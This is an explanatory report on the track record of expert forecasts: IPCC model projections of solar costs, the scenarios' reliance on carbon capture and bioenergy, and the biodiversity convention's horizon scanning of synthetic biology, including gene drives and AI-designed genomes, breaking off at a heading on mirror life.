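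Many manufactured goods follow a pattern called Wright's law, or the learning curve, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time the total number produced doubles. Creutzig (2017), in *Guest Post*, a Carbon Brief article about his team's research, gives the rate for solar panels as about 23%. The cost after *n* doublings is then the starting cost × 0.77ⁿ. A panel that costs $100 today would cost $77 after one doubling and about $27 after five, when the world would have 32 times as many panels.

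If the five doublings take ten years, growth is about 41% a year. The table compares that path with one where the modeller sets a floor of $50 and another where the modeller caps growth at 19% a year, which allows only two and a half doublings in the decade.

| Year | No limits | Floor of $50 | Growth capped at 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $77 | $77 | $88 |
| 4 | $59 | $59 | $77 |
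| 6 | $46 | $50 | $67 |
| 8 | $35 | $50 | $59 |
| 10 | $27 | $50 | $52 |

Either limit leaves the panel costing nearly twice as much as it should in year ten. A learning rate of 10% with no limits would have a similar effect, giving $59 after five doublings. So someone who sees only the final cost can't tell which setting caused the error. The settings also reinforce one another. If solar is expensive in the model, the model builds less of it, so there are fewer doublings, the cost stays high, and the model builds even less.

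### Projected and actual costs

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence of error. It compiles 2,905 projections, all from integrated assessment models, of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. At these rates, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 on the average projection and at least $54 on the most optimistic one, but it actually cost about $20.

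The 2,905 projections are less evidence than they appear to be, because only a handful of models produced them. The models still performed poorly, since every run was too high.

Projections of growth were also too low. Creutzig looked at the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy. Modellers often use its scenarios to calibrate those in IPCC reports. The IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by 38% a year on average. Growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by nearly 6 in a decade, while 38% multiplies it by 25. The gap did not shrink in later editions.

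In *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology* (2021), Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte compiled 1,550 scenarios from journals and other influential reports. The IPCC's scenarios consistently had less solar power and higher capital costs than the rest. Victoria and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about energy models in *Solar photovoltaics is ready to power a sustainable future* (2021). Way and colleagues cite that paper among several studies that found models too pessimistic about renewables.

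The literature included more optimistic scenarios, but the IPCC's collection underrepresented them, which matters for its defence that it only assesses the literature. Some of the scenarios outside the collection may have come from groups that wanted solar to succeed, but on the evidence so far those groups were more accurate.

The models did better on wind. Way and colleagues compared their own forecasts with the most optimistic projections they could find from integrated assessment models and the IEA. The models' projected costs were substantially higher than the paper's forecasts for solar power, batteries and the electrolysers that make hydrogen, but only slightly higher for wind. Battery costs had been falling by 12% a year since 1995, much like solar's. The models seem to do worst on small, standardised, mass-produced products.

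### Which explanation fits

Creutzig's first explanation is policy. Germany guaranteed solar producers a good price, California required its utilities to buy renewable power, and households were willing to pay extra for panels. Models missed these effects because they usually reduce all climate policy to a single carbon price and assume that everyone buys the cheapest option. If policy were the only cause, the modellers' error would be excusable.

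That can't be the full explanation, though. Way and colleagues charted only past cost projections from scenarios with the strictest emissions cuts and the fastest technical progress, and these were still far too high. Even Greenpeace, which supports solar power, underestimated its growth.

Outdated inputs, another possible explanation, don't account for why the 2,905 projections had costs falling too slowly. Model runs published in 2014 and 2018 still started from 2010, even though solar had become much cheaper by then, but an old starting price affects the level of projected costs rather than how fast they fall. Even with a perfect price for 2010, a model that let costs fall by only 2.6% a year would have been badly wrong by 2020.

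That points to weak learning and floor costs. Way and colleagues plotted the floors that modellers had used since 1997 and found that real costs had repeatedly fallen below them. To test the effect, Creutzig's team entered solar's actual growth and costs into REMIND, a widely used model, and revised the learning rate. Solar then supplied 30% of the world's electricity in 2050 with a high floor and up to 50% with a lower one, so the floor alone accounted for up to 20 percentage points. An earlier comparison of models, which fed into the IPCC's work, had given 5% to 17%. Creutzig's team changed several other inputs at once, so we can't tell from its results how much each of those mattered.

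Floor costs can be reasonable. In 2021 Way and colleagues wrote that they knew of no good evidence for them, but one of those colleagues, Doyne Farmer, has since found evidence of one for wind. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades. If that continues, wind power will never cost much less than $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar's installation costs have fallen about as fast as its panel costs, so modellers had no similar evidence for a floor on the cost of solar.

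The effect of growth caps is harder to isolate. Way and colleagues call the limits "seemingly arbitrary", and slow assumed growth would certainly have held back learning. Some scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's latest assessment have less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has already installed. Most likely, cost floors and weak learning kept projected costs too high, caps kept projected growth too low, and each problem made the other worse. Creutzig adds that the models were too optimistic about solar's rivals, such as carbon capture. Negotiation between governments can't have caused the errors, because they were in the models before any delegate saw a summary.

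### "Scenarios are not forecasts"

Modellers' standard reply to such criticism is that scenarios explore what could happen and do not predict what will. Way and colleagues are open to this reply because they use "projection" and "forecast" interchangeably. It is a good defence of RCP8.5, whose assumption of no climate policy did not hold, and of the IPCC's 1990 warming projection, which is more accurate once the emissions are corrected.

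It does not work for solar costs. The condition in these scenarios was usually a policy or a limit on emissions. The modellers either assumed the cost of solar themselves or calculated it from a learning rate, a floor and a cap that they had chosen, so it was in effect a forecast.

The errors were also all in one direction. If the modellers had honestly explored a range of possible costs, some of the 2,905 projections would have been too low, but none was. Jaxa-Rozen's explanation to pv magazine (2021) was that the IPCC's scenarios are designed mainly to vary the type and ambition of climate policy, and that technology has been "somewhat less of a focus". A government could therefore read hundreds of scenarios covering a wide range of policies, nearly all with expensive solar power. Its officials would not learn this from the usual warning that scenarios are not predictions.

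Errors in this direction also make climate policy look more expensive than it is. Way and colleagues used their own cost forecasts to estimate that replacing most fossil fuels within about twenty years would save around $14 trillion by 2070, compared with leaving the energy system roughly as it is. This excludes any benefit from less warming. The estimate is itself a conditional projection, because it assumes that solar, wind and batteries keep up their rapid growth for another decade.

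### Asking experts or extending the trend

The IPCC could have got its cost figures in other ways. One is expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for their best guess of a future cost and a range they are fairly sure will contain it. Another is to extend the historical trend statistically, either by assuming that costs fall at a steady rate each year (Moore's law) or by using the learning curve. Meng, Way and colleagues tested both methods on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They made statistical forecasts using only data available at various past dates, then compared these and the experts' old answers with actual costs in 2019.

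The central forecasts from trend lines were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and the trend-line ranges contained the real costs much more often. Experts tended to give narrower ranges, which suggests they were overconfident as well as pessimistic. Social pressure may be part of the reason. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz in 2021 that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict a fall of 80% in ten years. The cost of solar fell by almost exactly that much between 2010 and 2020. Experts do change their minds once a trend has become obvious. Wind specialists lowered their cost forecasts after five years of falling costs, and *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) gives the new range for 2050.

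Like the other methods, the trend lines underestimated progress in almost every technology. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, cautions that the study covered one period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. A decade of generous subsidies for clean energy may have made extrapolation look better or worse than it usually is.

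Way and colleagues ran a broader test on about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. Much of this research comes from one Oxford group that promotes its own forecasting method, and Rupert Way worked on both studies. Still, the actual costs are public, and the models were plainly wrong about them.

Trend lines have a serious limitation for any panel that studies emerging technologies, because most technologies never become much cheaper and a new one has too little history to show whether it will. Even where there is a history, the result can depend on how the forecaster sets up the curve. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of hydrogen electrolysers, found that the same learning rate gave materially different costs depending on which defensible version of the learning curve was used. The versions might differ,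 for example, in whether they assume that manufacturers learn from one another worldwide or only within their own region.

Experts may be more useful if researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which Sievert and colleagues asked specialists to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customised, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tested it on solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, their projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. A panel could use this method before a technology has a cost record. However, three energy technologies are a small sample, and the researchers already knew the actual costs when they ran the test.

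### Where the models stand in 2026

The models have improved a great deal. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios, produced by 13 integrated assessment models, from the IPCC's sixth assessment database. For each scenario, they calculated what solar and wind should cost in 2040 given how much of each the scenario builds. The wind projections were in line with their forecasts, with 38% above the median forecast, but more than 85% of the solar projections were above the median forecast for solar.

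Baumgärtner and Farmer traced the remaining gap mainly to old data. Many of the scenarios overstate what solar power costs today, and once they corrected the starting figure, most of the scenarios came close to the median forecast. Outdated inputs therefore seem to explain most of the remaining gap, though they can't explain the errors of the 2010s. The IPCC's schedule makes the problem worse. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the energy scenarios for the last assessment were several years old by the time climate modellers had finished running them. The new set uses emissions data up to 2023, but the same delay will affect any cost figures that modellers don't update.

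*Clean technology cost projections* (2025), a paper from outside the Oxford group that compiles cost data for energy modellers, also notes that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

Baumgärtner and Farmer's benchmark is itself a forecast, and nobody will know for years whether it is right. They expect solar power to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the historical trend continues, or $12 to $15 if solar's growth slows as the market fills up. The average across countries today is nearer $100. They are more confident that the range of scenarios is too narrow. No scenario in the database has solar costs below the 15th percentile of their forecast. If their forecast is right, there is roughly a one in seven chance that solar will again turn out cheaper than in any of the IPCC's scenarios.

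## Technologies assumed in advance: carbon capture and bioenergy in climate scenarios

The integrated assessment models that overestimated the cost of solar power also had to keep warming within a set limit. In most scenarios, they did so partly by relying on power stations that burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide, a technology that barely existed.

A built-in assumption is a technology that a scenario needs to reach its target and that readers then take as expected, though nobody has forecast that it will arrive. A modeller adds the technology to the list of options with a price and a limit on its growth, the model uses it, and an official reads that the world can stay below 2°C at a tolerable cost. That conclusion still depends on the technology becoming available, but this condition is listed among the model's settings, where few readers look.

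Carbon capture and storage (CCS) separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory and pumps it deep underground. At a coal plant, this only cuts emissions. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) could, in theory, also reduce the carbon dioxide already in the air. Crops or trees absorb the gas as they grow, a power station burns them, and the operator captures the carbon dioxide and buries it. This works only if growing the crops releases little carbon.

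### Why a model leaves removals until late in the century

Modellers often turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that the world can still emit. Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, put the budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C at no more than 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015, about 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time. The model then looks for the cheapest way to stay within the budget:

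1. The budget usually covers the net total for the century, so a tonne removed in 2085 cancels a tonne emitted in 2025.
2. The model discounts future costs. At 5% a year, $200 spent in 60 years' time counts today as 200 ÷ 1.05⁶⁰, or about $11.
3. Suppose avoiding a tonne in 2025 costs $50 and removing one with BECCS in 2085 will cost $200. The model compares $50 with $11, so it emits the tonne now and removes it later.
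4. It repeats the trade for billions of tonnes, until it runs into whatever limits the modeller has set on land, storage or growth.

At a discount rate of 2%, the $200 would count as $61 and the model would cut the emissions in 2025 instead. Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, measured the effect in WITCH, a model that has supplied scenarios to the IPCC. These are their results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, with both BECCS and direct air capture (machines that strip carbon dioxide from ordinary air) available:

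| Result | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price at the start, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net zero emissions | 2072 | 2079 |
| Later net removals, as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |

The lower discount rate reduces net removals by about 300 billion tonnes. The higher rate brings net zero forward by seven years to leave time for removing earlier emissions, so the earlier date does not indicate greater ambition. Most detailed models use 5% to 6%, close to market interest rates, while surveys of experts support 2% or 3% for problems that last this long. Emmerling and colleagues, who are modellers themselves, recommend the lower figures.

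The use of net removals in a scenario also depends on how the modeller writes the target. If the limit applies only in 2100, the model can exceed it for decades and come back, but if it applies every year, net removals after the peak bring little benefit. *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* (Johansson, Azar and colleagues, 2020) compared formulations in two models and found that the amount of net removal depended largely on this choice. Much of the demand for BECCS therefore comes from decisions that modellers make before they run their models.

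### How many scenarios depend on removals

The IPCC's 2014 report included 116 scenarios in the group most likely to keep warming below 2°C. Fuss and colleagues found that 101 of them needed global net emissions to fall below zero after 2050. The number that relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) differs somewhat, because a scenario can use BECCS just to offset part of its remaining emissions. BECCS was the most common removal technology in the models. In the scenarios, it removed 2 to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, and in some it removed 1,000 billion tonnes or more over the century, which nearly doubled the carbon budget. *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) put the land needed for the crops at one to two times the area of India.

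By the IPCC's 2022 report, almost every scenario that met the Paris temperature goal relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) counts 540 such scenarios in the report's database, of which 516 (96%) use BECCS and 146 (27%) use direct air capture. According to the IPCC's *CDR Factsheet*, which carries a notice that the IPCC has not endorsed it, every modelled scenario that limits warming to 2°C or less includes carbon removal, though the factsheet also counts planting forests as removal.

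### What companies built

The IPCC published a special report on carbon capture in 2005, and companies announced a first wave of projects around 2010. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, calculate that the world would have had about 270 million tonnes of yearly capacity by 2022 if companies had built all of these projects. Actual capacity that year was about 40 million tonnes.

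Growth has picked up since. The *GSR 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) from the Global CCS Institute, a think tank that promotes the technology, gives 51 million tonnes for 2024 and 64 million for 2025. Carbon Brief's *Does the world need ‘carbon capture and storage’ to reach net-zero?* gives 62.5 million for February 2026. The IEA's 2026 update put total potential capacity at around 425 million tonnes, about the same as a year earlier, though the timeline for much of it had changed.

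| Yearly capture capacity | Million tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|
| Operating, February 2026 | 62.5 |
| Total potential capacity, 2026 | About 425 |
| Median IPCC pathway for 2°C, in 2030 | 300 |
| Median IPCC pathway for 1.5°C, in 2030 | 900 |
| IEA net-zero scenario, in 2030 (2023 edition) | 1,000 |
| IEA net-zero scenario, in 2030 (2021 edition) | 1,700 |

Even these totals overstate how much carbon dioxide the technology has removed from the air, because nearly all the projects are at sites that extract or process fossil fuels, where they only prevent new emissions. Li and Levey report in *First complete record of global underground CO₂ storage gives hope during COP30* that companies have stored 383 million tonnes since 1996, equal to about four days of the world's fossil emissions.

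Forests account for nearly all deliberate carbon dioxide removal, at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal (2026) estimates that all the newer methods combined, including BECCS, remove about one million tonnes a year. The 2014 scenarios required BECCS alone to remove at least 2,000 times that amount each year by 2050.

The IPCC did point out the gap. Its 2022 Summary for Policymakers describes current rates of CCS deployment as "far below those in modelled pathways", in a sentence that governments approved (quoted in *IPCC WGIII Report*, a 2022 digest by the carbon capture research programme IEAGHG). That sentence appeared seventeen years after the special report, when the first wave had already failed.

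### Did the scenarios make delay look affordable?

Anderson and Peters argue that because the models assume perfect knowledge of future technologies and give little weight to future costs, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) "licenses the ongoing combustion of fossil fuels". They warn that a government that cut emissions too slowly will have caused only a small, temporary overshoot if removals work, but that the world could be heading for about 4°C of warming if they fail, with poor communities that emit little suffering most. They call this a "moral hazard par excellence" and want governments to plan on the premise that removals will not work at scale, while still funding research.

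Emmerling's results support the economic claim, but the political one is harder to establish. Anderson and Peters name no government that postponed a cut because of a scenario, and they write that policymakers do not understand how much carbon removal the models assume. The scenarios could still have influenced those policymakers, since an official who has never heard of BECCS may have heard that 2°C is within reach. But this evidence does not show how much delay the scenarios caused, and governments had many other reasons to put off cutting emissions.

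Hilaire, Minx and colleagues, a group that included several modellers, reviewed 138 studies in *Negative emissions and international climate goals* (2019) and offered a partial defence. The 2014 report did warn about land, food prices, biodiversity and the burden on later generations, although they concede that these warnings were scattered over five chapters and hard to find. They also found 2°C scenarios with no explicit removals, which cut emissions much more steeply in the near term. For 1.5°C, they concluded that removals were unavoidable.

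Some of the demand for removals does not depend on discounting. Fuss and colleagues cite a comparison of ten climate models that contain no economics, in which two-thirds needed net removals after 2050 to stay on a low-warming path. Farming will also keep emitting methane and nitrous oxide, and something has to offset them. This seems to me the strongest defence of removals in the scenarios, though it justifies only some removals, not the hundreds of billions of tonnes that a 5% discount rate adds.

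Gidden and colleagues make the common point that scenarios are not designed as predictions. This caveat matters more here than it did for solar costs, because nobody yet knows whether governments will pay for BECCS after 2050. Modellers have also changed their practice. Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming* notes that the 2022 report explored futures with limited carbon removal more thoroughly than earlier reports did.

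In the 2026 exercise that Gidden and colleagues describe, eight global modelling teams ran the same scenario with immediate action and with a ten-year delay. The delay added about 0.15°C to peak warming and required about 28% more carbon removal between net zero and 2100. Readers can see the effects of delay much more easily in these results than they could in 2014.

### A ceiling from past growth

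Kazlou and colleagues estimated how fast carbon capture could plausibly grow and compared the IPCC's pathways with their estimates. For the period to 2030, they applied past failure rates to companies' announced plans. Of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018, 88% never materialised. Today's plans are spread across more industries, which would lower the expected failure rate to 76%. As an optimistic case, they used 45%, the share of planned American nuclear capacity that failed between 1972 and 1982. The resulting estimates for 2030 range from 70 million tonnes a year, if the 88% failure rate persists, to 370 million, if plans double by 2025 and only 45% fail.

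For the 2030s, the analysis applied the growth rates that nuclear, wind and solar power reached at a similar share of their markets, which allows at most 4.3 billion tonnes a year by 2040. After that, it limited yearly additions to the fastest rate nuclear power ever reached, relative to the size of its market.

Only 10% of the pathways passed all three tests, and almost all of those stored less than 600 billion tonnes by 2100, compared with up to about 1,400 billion in the full set. Only one of the pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot passed, and it uses no carbon capture.

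The figure of 600 billion tonnes comes from the pathways that passed the tests, so it depends on which technologies the researchers chose for comparison. If no projects failed and carbon capture grew as fast as the scrubbers that remove sulphur from smokestacks, the figure would rise to about 1,100 billion, which Kazlou and colleagues consider highly unrealistic. A method based on past growth will also fail to anticipate any technology that grows faster than those before it.

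Events so far fit the pessimistic end of the range better. The optimistic case needed about 600 million tonnes of capacity, built or planned, by 2025, well above the IEA's figure of 425 million. If 45% of the unbuilt capacity in the IEA's figure fails, the world would have roughly 260 million tonnes, and if 88% fails, about 105 million. Both totals are below the 2030 level in the median 2°C pathway, and companies may not finish the projects by then.

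### Factory products and building sites

This record and that of solar power suggest that modellers underestimated small, mass-produced technologies and overestimated large plants built one at a time. According to Creutzig and colleagues, as reported by the trade news site Utility Dive, small "granular" technologies get cheaper and spread faster because they carry less risk for each buyer, go through many more rounds of improvement, and suit more places. The study found that the models behind the IPCC's scenarios underrepresent small technologies and favour burning coal and biomass.

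The split that Baumgärtner and Farmer found in wind power costs, between turbines and everything else, fits the same pattern. The two errors may also be connected. A model that overestimates the cost of solar power will select more of the competing technologies, so part of the carbon capture in these scenarios could result from the solar error.

There is good evidence that experts underestimated solar power, but only thin evidence that they overestimated carbon capture and nuclear power. For solar, researchers compared thousands of projected costs with a decade of actual costs. For carbon capture, the evidence is mostly a comparison of what companies planned with what they built, plus scenarios for 2030 that can't be checked yet. The evidence for nuclear power is weaker still. The 45% failure rate covers one country's plans from the decade of the oil crises, and it isn't evidence that an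 expert body's projections were too high.

Policy could also explain much of the difference. Solar power had subsidies, while burying carbon dioxide mostly earns nothing unless a government taxes or regulates emissions. Large plants have also sometimes spread quickly, as sulphur scrubbers did. In Kazlou and colleagues' data, nuclear power at its peak added capacity faster, relative to the electricity market, than wind or solar power has worldwide.

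## Horizon scanning: what the biodiversity convention's experts flagged in synthetic biology

The modellers behind the IPCC's scenarios misjudged technologies that engineers already knew well. Expert groups under the Convention on Biological Diversity have instead had to notice developments in synthetic biology at an early stage. These groups reported in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2024 and 2026, and raised two issues years before governments acted on them. But their most systematic scan, in 2023–24, mostly picked subjects that were already familiar, and it left out a hypothetical organism that 38 scientists publicly warned about ten months later.

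Synthetic biology has no sharp boundary. Genetic engineers in the 1990s typically moved a single gene from one species to another, such as a bacterial insecticide gene into maize. Synthetic biologists are more likely to design a DNA sequence on a computer, order it from a company and build several new functions into a cell at once. They have engineered yeast to make the precursor of artemisinin, a malaria drug that otherwise comes from a plant. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2015) gives the working definition of the field, "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology" that makes it faster and easier to design or modify living things. Governments accepted this as a starting point but still argue about what it covers.

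### How 57 trends became five

The 2023–24 scan began with 54 trends that the secretariat drew from the 2019 group's report, a technical study, an online forum, and submissions from governments and organisations, so people around the convention had already noticed most of them. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the multidisciplinary Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2023), each member could then pick or propose up to five items. Their choices, including three new items, produced the shortlist of 37.

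In October 2023 the members scored each shortlisted item from 1 to 1,000, based on its effects on the convention's aims, its relevance to governments and its urgency. Because some people give high scores to everything, the group converted the scores to z-scores. It subtracted each member's average from their score for an item, then divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely that member's scores are spread. The table shows this calculation for two invented members and three items.

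| Item | Member A's mark | Member B's mark | Total of marks | A's z-score | B's z-score | Total of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | +1.22 | −0.71 | +0.52 |
| Y | 700 | 250 | 950 | 0 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Z | 500 | 100 | 600 | −1.22 | −0.71 | −1.93 |

X comes first on the raw marks because A marks generously, but Y comes first on the z-scores, which give B's strong preference as much weight as A's.

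The group kept the 17 items with a positive total. Because each member's z-scores add up to zero, roughly half of any list will tend to come out positive, whether its items are alarming or trivial. Being on the priority list therefore meant only that members rated an item above the average for that list.

The group then chose five of the 17 for detailed assessment, through what the Convention on Biological Diversity calls an "indicative preference exercise" and further sorting. The five included self-limiting insects, which are engineered males whose offspring die before adulthood, so the wild population shrinks and the new gene disappears with it. They also included self-spreading vaccines, which are live engineered viruses that pass from one wild animal to another, immunising each against a disease such as rabies, and gene drives, which are genetic changes that a parent passes to more than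 the usual half of its offspring, so they can spread through a whole population.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Prioritized list of trends and issues in synthetic biology* (2024) compiles the expert group members' estimates of when each development would arrive. The final text, which the group adopted about two weeks later, was often vaguer.

| Subject | Members' estimates, January 2024 | Final text, February 2024 |
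|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Already in use; large investments within 5 years | New proteins from start-ups on the market in 3 to 5 years |
| Gene drives | Field trials in 5 to 10 years; releases against disease carriers in 3 to 5 | Release "not imminent" |
| Self-limiting insects | Field trials of newer kinds within 10 years | Two kinds of mosquito already on sale in Brazil; trials of others from 2024 |
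| Self-spreading vaccines | Release possible in under 5 years | Uncertain, though a pandemic could speed it up |
| Unequal participation of developing countries | A current problem | A long-standing problem |

The gene-drive estimates put releases before the field trials that would normally come first, presumably because the secretariat merged answers from different members. The final text dropped the numbers, which removed the contradiction but made the statement much harder to check.

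This list is weak as a horizon scan, which is supposed to find things that few people have noticed. Companies and researchers had been testing self-limiting insects outdoors since 2010, the convention's experts had been discussing gene drives for years, the group itself called inequality long-standing, and AI was already widely known by early 2024. Only self-spreading vaccines were arguably still obscure. The list makes more sense as a set of subjects that members wanted governments to discuss.

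### What the reviewers objected to

The secretariat invited comments and received 16 submissions, from six member governments, the United States and nine organisations. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthesis of peer review comments on the outcomes and methodology* (2024) summarises them. Three member governments and five organisations welcomed the results. One government rejected the conclusions, and another disagreed with the list of 17.

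Several reviewers thought the text dwelt on possible harms and neglected benefits. Others said that the group lacked the expertise to assess its own priorities, and that its generalisations showed this. One government wanted specialists from the World Health Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health to help with the vaccines. Reviewers also disagreed about the risk from an engineered vaccine virus. One thought it would probably lose its added gene over time and become harmless, while others considered the risk high because viruses evolve and there is little research.

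Members used scoring to narrow the list to 17 topics but not to cut it to five, so the complaint that they had chosen topics by debate instead of standardised scoring was half right. The complaint about missing citations was also fair. Members had supplied references, which the secretariat listed in its January compilation, but the assessment that went to governments contained almost no citations.

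Reviewers also said the group had too little time, and the record supports them. Experts from seven governments missed the first meeting, some because they could not get Canadian visas. The secretariat had commissioned a literature review to check the list and find omissions, but outside reviewers were still reading it when the group met for the last time, so the group settled its conclusions without a finished, independent check.

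### Digital sequence information

The groups' best early prediction concerned the convention's rules on sharing benefits, which let a country claim a share when a company uses its plants, animals or microbes. These rules work when the company has to collect a sample in that country. But a company can now download a gene sequence from a public database, have the DNA made, and put it in yeast without contacting the country where the organism lives. Diplomats call such sequence data "digital sequence information".

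In September 2015, some members of the first group noted "the potential for the unequitable use of digital genetic information". Some also called for tools to trace where the genetic resources used in synthetic biology came from. Digital genetic information became one of the convention's main disputes, and in December 2022 governments agreed to set up a global system for sharing the benefits from its use. In 2024, at the COP in Cali, Colombia, they adopted the system's rules and created the Cali Fund. Companies that profit from sequence data, in sectors such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should now pay into the fund.

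The warning came seven years before the decision and nine before the fund. It is the clearest success on the list, but a modest one. The experts noticed that an existing practice, sharing sequences in public databases, would undermine an existing agreement. That is probably easier than predicting a new technology, and scientists had been sharing sequences this way since the 1980s. The warning was also a single sentence from some members. The claim that the group first identified the issue comes from its successor, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2019), when the issue was already widely seen as important.

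It is hard to say how much the warning contributed to the result, because countries with many species and few biotechnology companies had an interest in the subject and would probably have raised it anyway. Uptake was also weaker than the existence of a fund suggests, since the payment rates are only indicative and governments are not obliged to make companies pay.

### Gene drives

In 2015, researchers demonstrated gene drives built with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, in yeast, fruit flies and mosquitoes. A gene drive could make malaria mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite, or wipe the mosquitoes out. Because gene drives are designed to spread, they would be hard to recall and would not stop at borders.

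Governments were slow to respond at first. At the end of 2016 they declined to develop new guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives and closed the expert group that might have written it, according to Ricarda Steinbrecher of the Federation of German Scientists, who later sat on the 2023–24 scanning group. The campaign site GMWatch quotes her in *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016).

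In December 2017 the next synthetic biology group called the question of gene drives "particularly relevant and urgent", according to extracts from its report in *Protocole de Carthagène*, a bulletin from Réseau Semences Paysannes, a French network of farmers who save their own seed. The group was unusually specific. It said that existing risk assessment methods might be inadequate, because nobody had experience of releasing organisms with gene drives, and that new guidelines would be useful. It also warned that an island should not count as a contained test site unless someone had shown that it was contained.

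Governments took this up in stages:

1. In 2018 the COP noted the group's conclusion that developers might need the consent of indigenous peoples before a release that affected them, according to the decision text on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties. Governments also agreed to consider whether gene drives needed their own guidance.
2. In 2020 the secretariat circulated a commissioned study, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Study on risk assessment* (2020), which applied the treaty's criteria for new guidance to gene drives.
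3. In 2022 governments decided to go ahead, with a focus on mosquitoes. They chose not to write similar guidance for engineered fish.
4. In 2024 they "welcomed" the finished guidance, which is voluntary.

The lead time was again about seven years. The link between the warning and the response is much clearer than for sequence data, because the group asked for a particular document and governments had it written. The document also arrived in time, since in 2019 the experts classed every gene drive on their list as still at the laboratory stage, and in 2024 they did not expect a release soon.

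The mosquito guidance does not cover gene drives in rodents, which had worried the experts. The 2019 group listed a gene drive in mice for conservation. Researchers hope to use such drives against invasive rodents on islands, so the warning about islands applies most directly to rodents.

The 2017 warning was probably not premature, even though release was still not imminent more than six years later. The group gave no date. It argued that governments should prepare before anyone was ready to release anything, and preparing took them seven years.

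### AI-designed proteins and genomes

In a June 2019 report, the experts listed the use of machine learning "for the redesign of biological systems" as an example of increasingly sophisticated methods. This was seventeen months before the AI system AlphaFold's breakthrough in predicting protein shapes, but the mention was only a phrase in a longer list.

The 2024 assessment was much more specific. It named AI tools that write new protein sequences, and the group expected start-ups to bring novel proteins to market within three to five years (2027–2029). The group found that developers were quickly taking up AI to engineer microbes and genetic elements, while plant breeders were moving more slowly. It expected some uses, such as AI-designed circuits inside living hosts, to take more than ten years. It saw the main obstacle as turning a computer's output into something that works in a cell,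 which still needed human experts.

Events have since moved in the direction the group described, but further than its examples, which were proteins and short stretches of DNA. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. The group's members had come closer in their earlier submissions, which mention "genomic-scale language models" as something biologists might soon use, but that phrase did not appear in the assessment.

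The group was right about the obstacle, however. People still had to build and test all the viral designs, and about 95% of them failed. The forecast about proteins on the market cannot be checked until 2027 at the earliest. It also lacks a definition of a novel protein, so people will probably disagree about how to score it.

Some reviewers of the 2024 text complained that it never explained how designing organisms with AI would harm biodiversity. The 2026 group tried harder to explain this. Twenty-eight experts attended its four-day meeting in Montreal in May. The group chose five priorities from 12 areas of recent development but had time to discuss only one, AI and computational biology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026) lists four possible benefits and ten possible harms.

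The benefits of using AI in synthetic biology include faster development of conservation tools and better models for predicting risks. The harm most relevant to biodiversity is that AI could help design "super-competitive" plants or microbes that would do damage if released. The group also listed deliberate misuse, less human oversight as laboratories automate, and the difficulty of assessing an organism when nobody can explain why the AI designed it that way. It worried that development would outpace regulators and that a few organisations would control most of the data.

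These are reasonable concerns, but the group called them preliminary and gave no dates, probabilities or order of importance. A regulator who read only the 2026 list would not know which to address first. The 2024 text had at least separated near developments from distant ones.

### Mirror life

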